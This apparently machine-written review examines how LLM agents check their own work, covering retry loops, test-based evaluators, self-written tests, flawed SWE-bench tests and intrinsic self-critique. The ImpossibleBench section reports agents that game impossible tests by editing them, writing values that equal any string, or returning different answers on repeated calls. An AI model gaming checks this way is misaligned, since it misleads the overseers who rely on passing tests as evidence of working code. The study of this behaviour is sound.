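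The filter that Zhang and colleagues tested worked because the simulation drew each result separately, so two corrupted results rarely resembled each other. In their calculator experiment, a repeated calculation always returned the same wrong number, so the filter would have accepted it every time.

When an agent checks a search result against a second source, the check is independent only if the second source didn't copy the first. To check a sub-agent's summary independently, the agent has to read the original document, because asking the sub-agent again may produce the same summary.

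An agent can catch a calculation error by checking the result with a different method, even if it has to use the same faulty tool. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the executor gives the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 as 9.161, because it multiplies every result by 1.3. The agent can check this answer by raising 2.5 to the power of 9.161. The correct result is about 4,400, but the executor would return about 5,700. Both numbers are far from 637.1, so something must be wrong.

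Checking a result with the reverse calculation doesn't catch every fault. If an executor only reversed the sign of its results, it would return −42 for 6 × 7. Dividing −42 by 7 gives −6, which the executor would show as 6, so the check would pass. The agent could catch this error by working out the sign itself.

This helps to explain where "verify" worked best. With the code executor, it cut the adoption of false sums from 21.6% to 8.0%, but the adoption of false logarithms only from 66.6% to 58.7%. An agent can add two numbers without the tool, but it may have no equally reliable way to compute a logarithm. In search, the instruction had even less chance to help, because a second query also returned falsified results. On the real web, a second query can reach a correct page, so "verify" would probably do better there than its score of 70.0% suggests.

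## Tests and other pass-or-fail checks

A coding agent can check its work more easily than a search agent because it can run its program against tests. The result is usually a pass or a failure, and in many loops, including Reflexion, it also determines whether the agent stops or tries again.

An evaluator in this position is a classifier, and two rates describe its accuracy. Let b be the share of correct attempts it accepts, and a the share of incorrect attempts it accepts. A perfect evaluator has b = 1 and a = 0; false rejects lower b, and false accepts raise a.

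A false reject of the first attempt can leave the agent worse off than it would have been without the loop, because the agent may replace a right answer with a wrong one. This can't happen with a false accept, which only keeps a wrong answer that the agent would have given without the loop.

### What Reflexion achieved

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues compared single attempts by GPT-4 with Reflexion on several sets of programming problems, measuring the percentage of problems solved. MBPP is a crowdsourced collection of short Python problems, and Rust is a stricter programming language than Python.

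| Problems | One attempt | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80 | 91 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60 | 68 |
| MBPP, Python | 80 | 77 |
| MBPP, Rust | 71 | 75 |
| LeetCode, hard (40 problems) | 7.5 | 15 |

In ALFWorld, a Reflexion agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of the 134 chores within 12 trials. The baseline agent could also retry after a failure, but without reflections it stopped improving after six or seven trials. ALFWorld suits the method because the simulator signals when a chore is done, so the loop can't end with an unfinished chore accepted as complete. Reflexion's gains on HotpotQA relied on oracle labels, so they provide little evidence about fallible evaluators.

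Reflexion brought no clear gain on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a requested product. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that the method fails on tasks that need a lot of varied exploration.

They also tested the method on the 50 Rust problems with parts of it removed. With neither tests nor reflections, GPT-4 solved 60%. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, because the agent could not tell when a program was already right and kept editing it. With tests but no reflections, it again solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. A difference of eight percentage points is only four problems, so the ordering is suggestive at best. It fits the idea that a model's diagnosis of a fault is useful only when something outside the model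 has established that the fault exists.

### Why the score fell on MBPP

Shinn and colleagues trace the MBPP result to false accepts. When a program passed the tests that the model had written, it was still wrong 16% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1% on HumanEval. This explains why the loop had little to gain on MBPP, but not why the score fell below that of a single attempt. For that, the agent must have turned right programs into wrong ones, which happens after false rejects. (A drop of three points could also be partly chance.)

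The published rates allow a rough reconstruction. On MBPP, 84% of the programs that passed the tests were right, and so were 59% of those that failed them. If these rates hold for first attempts, and a share x of first attempts passed, then x must reproduce the single-attempt score of 80%:

0.84x + 0.59(1 − x) = 0.80

This gives x = 0.84, so the tests flagged 16% of the programs. On HumanEval, where the two rates were 99% and 40%, the same equation gives x = 0.68, so the tests flagged 32%. The table divides all first attempts into four groups, in percentage points.

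| First attempt | MBPP, Python | HumanEval, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 70.6 | 67.1 |
| Wrong but accepted | 13.4 | 0.7 |
| Right but rejected (at risk) | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| Wrong and rejected (fixable) | 6.6 | 19.3 |

On HumanEval, the agent had more to gain than to lose by revising the rejected programs. The opposite was true on MBPP, where the loop also ended before the agent could fix a further 13.4 percentage points of wrong programs.

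The groups don't account for the whole difference. To gain 11 points on HumanEval, the agent must have repaired at least 57% of the wrong programs that its tests caught. If it had repaired and spoiled programs at the same rates on MBPP, its score there would still have risen by between half a point and four points. So either it handled rejections worse on MBPP, or the assumption about first attempts is wrong. The published rates may include later attempts, which would have a different mix of right and wrong programs.

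Shinn and colleagues prefer false rejects to false accepts because an agent may recognise a bad test and leave its program alone. This is reasonable if the agent treats a failed test as evidence rather than proof that the program is wrong, but the MBPP score suggests that GPT-4 often did not.

### A ceiling on retrying

An agent that retries until the evaluator accepts something can't do better than the accepted attempts allow. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that an attempt is right and accepted is pb, and the chance that it is wrong and accepted is (1 − p)a. Rejected attempts lead to another try, so they drop out. Of the answers that the loop eventually submits, the share that are right is

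pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

With p = 0.3, b = 0.95 and a = 0.1, this is 0.285 / 0.355, or about 80%. The evaluator accepts each attempt with probability s = pb + (1 − p)a, so an agent limited to N attempts submits a right answer with probability (pb / s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted | 29% | 47% | 59% | 71% | 79% | 80% |

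*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the formula also applies to a system that makes all N attempts first and then picks at random from the accepted ones.

The ceiling again follows from Bayes' rule. Before the check, the odds that an attempt is right are p : (1 − p), and acceptance multiplies them by b/a. Cutting a from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the ceiling from 80% to 89%, while raising b to 1 would bring it only to 81%. A proof checker should never accept an invalid proof, so a = 0 and the ceiling is 100%. If it rejects a valid proof, the only effect is that more attempts are needed.

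Rejecting correct work lowers an agent's success rate when it has no further attempt. Iyengar studied a coding agent in which a second model judged each patch before submission. With one attempt per problem, discarding patches that the judge rated below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some discarded patches were correct and nothing replaced them.

### Why a late pass is weaker evidence

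The formula treats every task as equally hard, but the tasks that still need retries after several failures tend to be the hard ones. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 27% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at 128 mathematics problems are correct. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

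*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this with two kinds of task. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with 60% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 5% correct, while the evaluator still accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. It then rejects 39% of attempts at easy tasks and 86% of attempts at hard ones, so each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 82% of the time, compared with 62% on the third attempt and 43% on the fifth. A pass after a string of failures therefore deserves less trust than an immediate one, unless the agent's attempts improve as it learns from the failures.

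Stroebl and colleagues found the same trend with real programs. They generated up to 1,000 solutions per problem with each of a range of models, accepted those that passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, and checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and slowly for others. One accepted program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The larger set exposed this error, which the ordinary tests had missed because they contained only whole numbers.

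How many attempts are worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses C, submitting an accepted answer is worthwhile only if its probability of being right is above C/(1 + C). For C = 4 that threshold is 80%, so in the example with easy and hard tasks the agent should give up after one failed attempt. In the HumanEval experiment with C = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four LLMs shown, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. According to the model with two kinds of task, almost none of the LLMs should have attempted the problems at all with C = 10.

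Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed, so many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried. Iyengar found that, across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because Stroebl and colleagues measured wrong programs as a share of those that passed, while Iyengar measured passing programs as a share of those that were wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, with 31% of its wrong programs passing, the figure is about 3%. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are probably subtler, so the same tests catch a smaller share of them as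 models improve.

### Asking more judges

Where there are no tests, an agent can ask other models whether an answer is right and take a majority vote. The vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.8. A majority vote of nine such calls accepted 95.5% of the right answers and 53.4% of the wrong ones, which is no improvement. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote would usually accept them too.

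The same procedure worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using nine calls instead of one reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers per question, raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 percentage points. To find out whether the procedure will help, someone has to test the judges on questions with known answers first.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

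Most real projects have no tests for code that hasn't been written yet, so an agent often writes its own. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 write ten tests for each problem and then use those tests to debug their programs. GPT-4o predicted the right output for 90% of its tests on HumanEval, but only 59% of its sets of tests were entirely correct. If the errors were spread randomly across tests, about 34% of the sets would have been entirely correct, so the errors cluster on certain problems. For the other three models, between 44% and 57% of the sets were entirely correct.

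A single wrong expected output in a test set makes every correct program fail. GPT-4o solved 92% of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt, but 41% of its test sets contained an error. Even if every wrong program had a faulty test set, about a third of all problems would still have paired a correct program with a test it had to fail. Only 8% of the programs were wrong at first, so acting on the test results could break far more programs than it could fix.

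The percentages of HumanEval problems solved after one round of debugging support this. "Details" means the model saw the input, expected output and actual output of the failed tests, and "verdict" means it learned only that the program had failed.

| | First attempt | Correct tests, details | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details | Own inputs, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 93.3 |
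| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 97.0 | 93.9 | 87.2 | 93.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.9 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.0 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 86.6 |

Every model's score rose when it revised its code using correct tests and fell when it used tests it had written itself. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed feedback from their own tests made the drop larger, presumably because a wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong target. Both models also scored higher on their first attempt than GPT-4 had with Reflexion, so they had even less to repair.

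On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o solved 46.0% at first and 49.3% after learning whether its programs passed tests it had written itself. More of its programs were wrong on this benchmark, so more of the rejections were correct. The other three models still solved fewer problems after the feedback than before, mainly because they broke correct programs for the easy problems. Self-written tests can therefore help a model on problems near the limit of its ability but harm it on problems it can already solve.

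The last column of the table shows results from a method that avoids the faulty expected outputs. The model saw the inputs it had written and a trace of the program's variables as it ran, but no expected output or verdict, so it had to judge for itself whether the program was right. For most of the models, about 97% of the inputs were valid, so this method kept the reliable part of each test. Three of the four models improved, but only by about a point.

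Agents from late 2025 seem to use tests in a similar way without instruction. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source Python projects. In the test files the agents wrote, commands that print a value outnumbered commands that check one. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote about 20 print commands and 5 checks per task. The model has to interpret a printed value after seeing it, whereas a check compares the output with the model's earlier guess about what it should be.

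Writing more tests was not associated with solving more problems. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the problems, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4%. Because the models differ in many other ways, Chen, Peng and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of them.

| | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Text read per task |
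|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in the number of problems solved is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the tests were useless. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Agents under both instructions could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly, so the experiment measures the value of extra test files rather than testing in general. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of problems under both instructions, including 27 under each that it didn't solve under the other. Some of that difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, because each condition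 was run only once.

### Tests that people write

Human-written tests are better, but they also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified scores agents using tests they never see, which come from the original fix for each problem. Three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the review found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

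More than a third of the 138 problems had tests that were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing the solution. One problem asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with any other name failed. Nearly a fifth had tests that checked for more than the description asked. In one, the original repair had fixed three faults in a mathematical function and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

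The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, an agent with no other information could score at most about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Some models had other information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one included a detail from the project's later release notes, which it must have learned in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on it, now carries the label "Flawed".

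A false reject of this kind is less harmful inside a loop where the agent can read the test. The agent can learn the expected name from an error message about a missing `get_annotation`, and adding it does no damage. But the agent is then doing something that the test requires and the user didn't ask for, and that habit is risky when the test is wrong.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this habit by altering the tests of existing programming problems so that no correct program could pass. The "one-off" version changed one expected result, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version kept the original check and added a second one that contradicted it. The instructions told the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had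 broken the instructions.

On the problems from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On competition problems, where the task fits in one file and its description is more exact, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. One plausible reason is that when the description is ambiguous, the agent takes a test as a more precise statement of what the user wants, which is harder to do when two checks contradict each other. Some of the agents' explanations fit this. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 justified one wrong change as necessary for "backward compatibility" with older code.

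Other passes are harder to explain innocently. In one problem, the tests required a single value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 defined a new type of value that compares as equal to any string. Other agents wrote code that counted the test's calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call, or they edited the test. Here a is high because the agent has written the program to be accepted, so passing the test is no longer evidence that the program works.

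The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the competition problems. GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the conflicting versions when told to implement the description and not to modify the tests. When also told to stop and report flawed tests, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate rose from 54% to 66% when Zhong and colleagues loosened the instructions.

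When agents could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, their average score on the unaltered SWE-bench problems rose from 80% to 83%, but their average pass rate on impossible ones also rose, from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests reduced that pass rate to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the unaltered problems. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write programs that recognised them. A second model that read the record of each run afterwards caught only 42% to 65% of the improper passes on SWE-bench.

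Another change that worked for OpenAI's models was to let the agent stop the run when it found an error in the task, by submitting a set phrase asking for human help. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench problems fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary problems. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

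## Self-critique without outside evidence

An agent with no test to run and no tool to query can still try to correct its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for this. In the paper's experiments, the model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, then answered again with the feedback in its context.

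Self-critique succeeds in one of two school mathematics problems from their appendix and fails in the other. In the first, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the missing quarter twice and arrived at $18. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it changed the total to $24, which is correct, but it attributed its error to the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which comes from the problem itself. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but after the same prompt it reported a nonexistent mistake in the calculation and changed its answer to a wrong one.

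### Why a second look might fail

Huang and colleagues object to self-correction by asking why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one in the first place. Rereading the answer adds no new information about the problem, so if the model had enough information to recognise the error, it should have had enough to avoid it. They suggest that a well-trained model's first answer is already the best it can do with the prompt. Asking for feedback adds a second prompt, which can lead the model away from that answer.

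This would be decisive for a reasoner that drew every consequence of what it knew, but an LLM does not do that. It writes its answer token by token, with a limited amount of computation for each token, and the finished answer can contain a contradiction that was not yet present halfway through.

Checking an answer can also take far less work than finding it. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), which asks for true or false values that make every clause of a logical formula true. A clause such as "x₁ or not x₂" is true if at least one of its parts is true. With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations to search, but checking one only requires reading each clause once. A model that can't search reliably may still be able to check a proposed answer. In the gift-bag problem, checking takes about as much work as solving, because the natural way to check the total is to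 work it out again, and a model that misread the problem may well misread it again.

Finally, a model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can make a chance mistake that a second attempt may avoid. But the model could get the same benefit by solving the problem again without a critique, and a vote over several such answers might work better.

### Oracle labels and the results of 2023

Several early papers reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to oracle labels. They repeated the procedure with and without labels on HotpotQA (answered from memory), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (everyday questions with five options each). The experimenters used the labels to stop the revision as soon as the answer was right. Without labels, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy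 in per cent, with up to two rounds of revision.

| | First answer | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

When labels are used to pick out the wrong answers for revision, the score can't fall, however bad the critique, because the model never revises a right answer. On multiple-choice questions, the labels also rule out options. A program that guessed at random among the remaining options would correct half of the wrong CommonSenseQA answers within two rounds. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, it would reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by revising them itself. Starting from GPT-4's, it would reach 91.0%,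 well above GPT-4's own 85.5% after revision. The gains on this benchmark are therefore not evidence that the models understood their mistakes.

Oracle runs are still useful as an upper bound, because a model that can't improve its answers with oracle access can't be expected to improve them without it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, uses them this way.

Unequal prompts can also inflate the gains. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but this requirement was unclear in the first prompt. Self-correction raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%, because the model was asked about missing concepts in the feedback step. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

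The paper's prompts may have made the results look worse than necessary. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. With a more neutral instruction to verify the answer, GPT-4-Turbo's score on 200 GSM8K problems went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem. Still, none of the three instructions tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 raised a score. All of these models date from 2023, so the results are mainly useful as history and as a lesson in how to test self-critique.

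### Repairs and damage

Whether revision helps depends on how often it turns wrong answers into right ones and the reverse. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that a round of revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it damages. After the round, accuracy is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

This is higher than p only if (1 − p)f is greater than ph. At p = 0.95, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so f must be more than 19 times h.

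The same condition can be written as p < f / (f + h). The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, above which a round of revision lowers accuracy. If f and h stayed constant across rounds and summed to less than 1, repeated revision would move accuracy steadily towards that level from above or below.

GPT-4's drop in accuracy on GSM8K fits this pattern. Its first answers were right on 191 of 200 questions. With labels, it repaired 4 of the 9 wrong answers. If it also repaired 4 without labels, it must have damaged 17 right answers to end with 178 right. That is a damage rate of about 9%, and any rate above about 2% would have lowered its accuracy.

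A damage rate that sounds low can cancel out a high repair rate. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called CorrectBench and reports both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using chain-of-verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its draft. Over three tasks, the model repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of right ones, which the paper describes as effective correction with little misjudgment. The last column below applies the formula to these rates and the model's accuracy without self-correction. AQUA is a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems.

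| Task | First answers right | Repaired (f) | Damaged (h) | Expected change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 |
| AQUA | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 |

On HotpotQA, the model corrected more than half of its wrong answers, but its accuracy would have barely improved because it started with many more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

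Chain-of-verification also had its largest gain on GPQA, where it raised the average score across a range of models from 18.6% to 37.4%. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so models that score below that probably have a problem other than weak reasoning, such as first answers that are missing or in the wrong format. A second pass can fix such problems without evaluating the reasoning. On GSM8K, the method raised the average from 86.5% to 92.2%, but asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single attempt gave 92.0%.

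Tie and colleagues also ran Reflexion with and without external tools. With tools, it raised the average score on all six benchmarks where they tried it. Without tools, it lowered the score on five of the six, by 10 to 19 points. They think weaker models without tools get stuck and repeat incorrect answers.

Some studies measure only how often revision fixes wrong answers. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked them to revise only the answers they got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat fixed 5 of 30, GPT-3.5 45 of 168 and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148. The models didn't revise their right answers, so these figures can't show whether revision would have helped overall. DeepSeek-Chat had 470 right answers, so its accuracy would have fallen if revision had also made more than about 1% of them wrong. For the other two models, the limit was 12%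 to 14%.

Li concludes that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors because the errors they still make are "deeper", more often a misunderstanding of the problem than a slip in arithmetic. This is plausible, and similar to how tasks left over after several failed attempts tend to be the hard ones. But the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat's measured repair rate of 16.7% is based on only 30 errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two rates. The models also classified the errors themselves.

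Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong when asked, but corrected 29% when told to check and fix them. In many of those cases, it seems to have solved the problem again and happened to get it right, without finding the mistake.

### Tasks with rules to check against

Self-critique has worked much better on planning problems. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested it on Blocksworld, where a hand rearranges stacked blocks one at a time. Each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block from the table only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

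The model first wrote a plan, then acted as its own critic. For each action in turn, it looked up the preconditions, checked whether they held, and wrote down the resulting state. If it found a fault, it tried again with the failed plan and the critique in its context, up to ten times. On problems with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%. When the model wrote each critique five times and took the majority verdict, the rate reached 89.3%. Replacing the critic with a perfect checker gave a rate only slightly higher, at 91.5%.

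They then simplified the critic's instructions step by step on 1,000 larger problems. Each row of the table leaves out more than the one above it.

| Critic | First plan right | After ten rounds | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes per critique | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| One critique | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| No worked examples | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| No definition of the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
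| No three-step procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| No request to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The gain almost vanished with the last version, which only asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning about it. The model made few calls because the critic usually accepted the plan immediately. This partly reconciles the result with the failures of 2023. A general request to review an answer did little here too, and nearly all the benefit came from a procedure that broke the check into steps simple enough that the model rarely got them wrong.

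A run in the appendix shows how the checks work. The first plan puts block 3 on block 2 and later includes a step to pick up block 2. The critic rejects the plan at that step because block 2 is no longer clear. The second plan calls for lifting block 3 while block 5 is on top of it. The third calls for picking up block 1 from the table when it is on block 4. Each plan clearly breaks a rule, and the critic correctly identifies the violation each time.

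At the end of the run, the plan printed as the critic's input is the first one again, which it had already rejected. But the critic goes through the steps of a different, valid plan and declares the plan correct. Either the appendix contains a printing error or the critic passed a bad plan by checking one it had not received. Overall, the critic's most common mistake was accepting invalid plans, and it very rarely rejected valid ones.

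The gain was smaller on a disguised version of Blocksworld, in which misleading words replaced the names of the actions. Accuracy rose from 22.3% to 37.8%, but even a perfect checker brought it only to 37.3%. The model had trouble finding a plan in this version, and better criticism could not fix that.

The set-up probably exaggerates the benefit of critique, because the planning prompt allowed only the plan as output, while the critic could write out every intermediate state. A planner allowed to write out the states before answering might have avoided many of the errors. Bohnet and colleagues don't report results for such a planner.

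Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks on which revision works. Besides SAT, they used two difficult benchmarks. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) consists of reasoning puzzles, some of them multiple-choice. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level questions selected because leading models of the time failed them. The study used only HLE's multiple-choice questions. The rates below are calculated from the reported numbers of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

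| Model and task | First answers right | Repaired (f) | Damaged (h) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 0.68 | 0.005 | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH, open answers | 35.3% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 0.17 | 0.63 | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0.74 | 0 | 100% |
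| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 0.12 | 0.77 | 14% |

On SAT problems, the models corrected most of their wrong answers and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones, as one would expect if they were checking the clauses. All five models improved, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%.

Scores on HLE also rose, but for a different reason. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 13.5% to 20.0%, gaining 30 right answers and losing 17, nearly two thirds of those it had at first. The net gain could still be due to chance. A model that ignored its first answer and chose again would be as likely to end up right after a wrong answer as after a right one. DeepSeek ended up right on 17% of the questions it had first got wrong and 37% of those it had first got right. Its second answers therefore depended partly on its first, but it seems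 to have been choosing again more than correcting mistakes.

Reshuffling answers can raise the score on HLE because of how its questions were chosen. The multiple-choice questions have at least five options, so random guessing would score up to 20%, and DeepSeek's first answers scored lower than that. When a question has a tempting wrong option, a model that drops its first choice for almost any reason will tend to become more accurate, moving up towards chance. A model with the same two rates would break even at 22% accuracy, so revision would lower its score if it first answered a quarter of the questions correctly.

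The BBEH results have a problem like the one in the planning study. On the open questions, the model was first prompted as a "precise short-answer engine" to give a short string or number, then prompted to write a new solution with reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's improvement from 35.3% to 47.0% may therefore come from being allowed to reason. Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, improved only from 80.9% to 82.3%.

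Across the 23 types of puzzle in BBEH, the average gain from revision was larger where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and where the puzzle needed more reasoning (0.54). On a film recommendation task, which scored low on both, revision lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Two LLMs rated how verifiable the answers were and how much reasoning the puzzles needed, so these ratings are only a rough guide.

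Revision worked worst when the model treated it as an order to change something. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that points to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns and scored lower as a result. The other models replaced theirs in 38% to 85% of turns and scored higher than they had before revising.

Self-critique works best when the rules are explicit, but in those cases a short program can often do the check without error. For example, a program can confirm that an assignment satisfies a formula, and Bohnet and colleagues used a standard program to score the plans. Self-critique is probably most useful for tasks such as planning a trip or scheduling meetings, where the constraints are clear to a reader but nobody has written them in a form that a program can check.

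### Revision compared with voting

Every round of revision takes extra model calls, which the agent could use to generate fresh answers instead. Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, with self-consistency, a majority vote over independent answers. The debate used three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

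| Answers generated | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate used six or nine answers to do about as well as a vote over three, though it looks effective when compared with a single answer. Huang and colleagues argue that debate is a kind of vote, in which the models settle on a common answer by discussion instead of counting, and that its gains are not evidence of self-correction.

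Neither of the two favourable studies controls for computation in this way. Stav and colleagues list the lack of sampling and self-consistency among their limitations. Bohnet and colleagues report the number of calls per problem, 14 for their best version and one for the baseline, but don't compare the critic with another method that uses the same number of calls.

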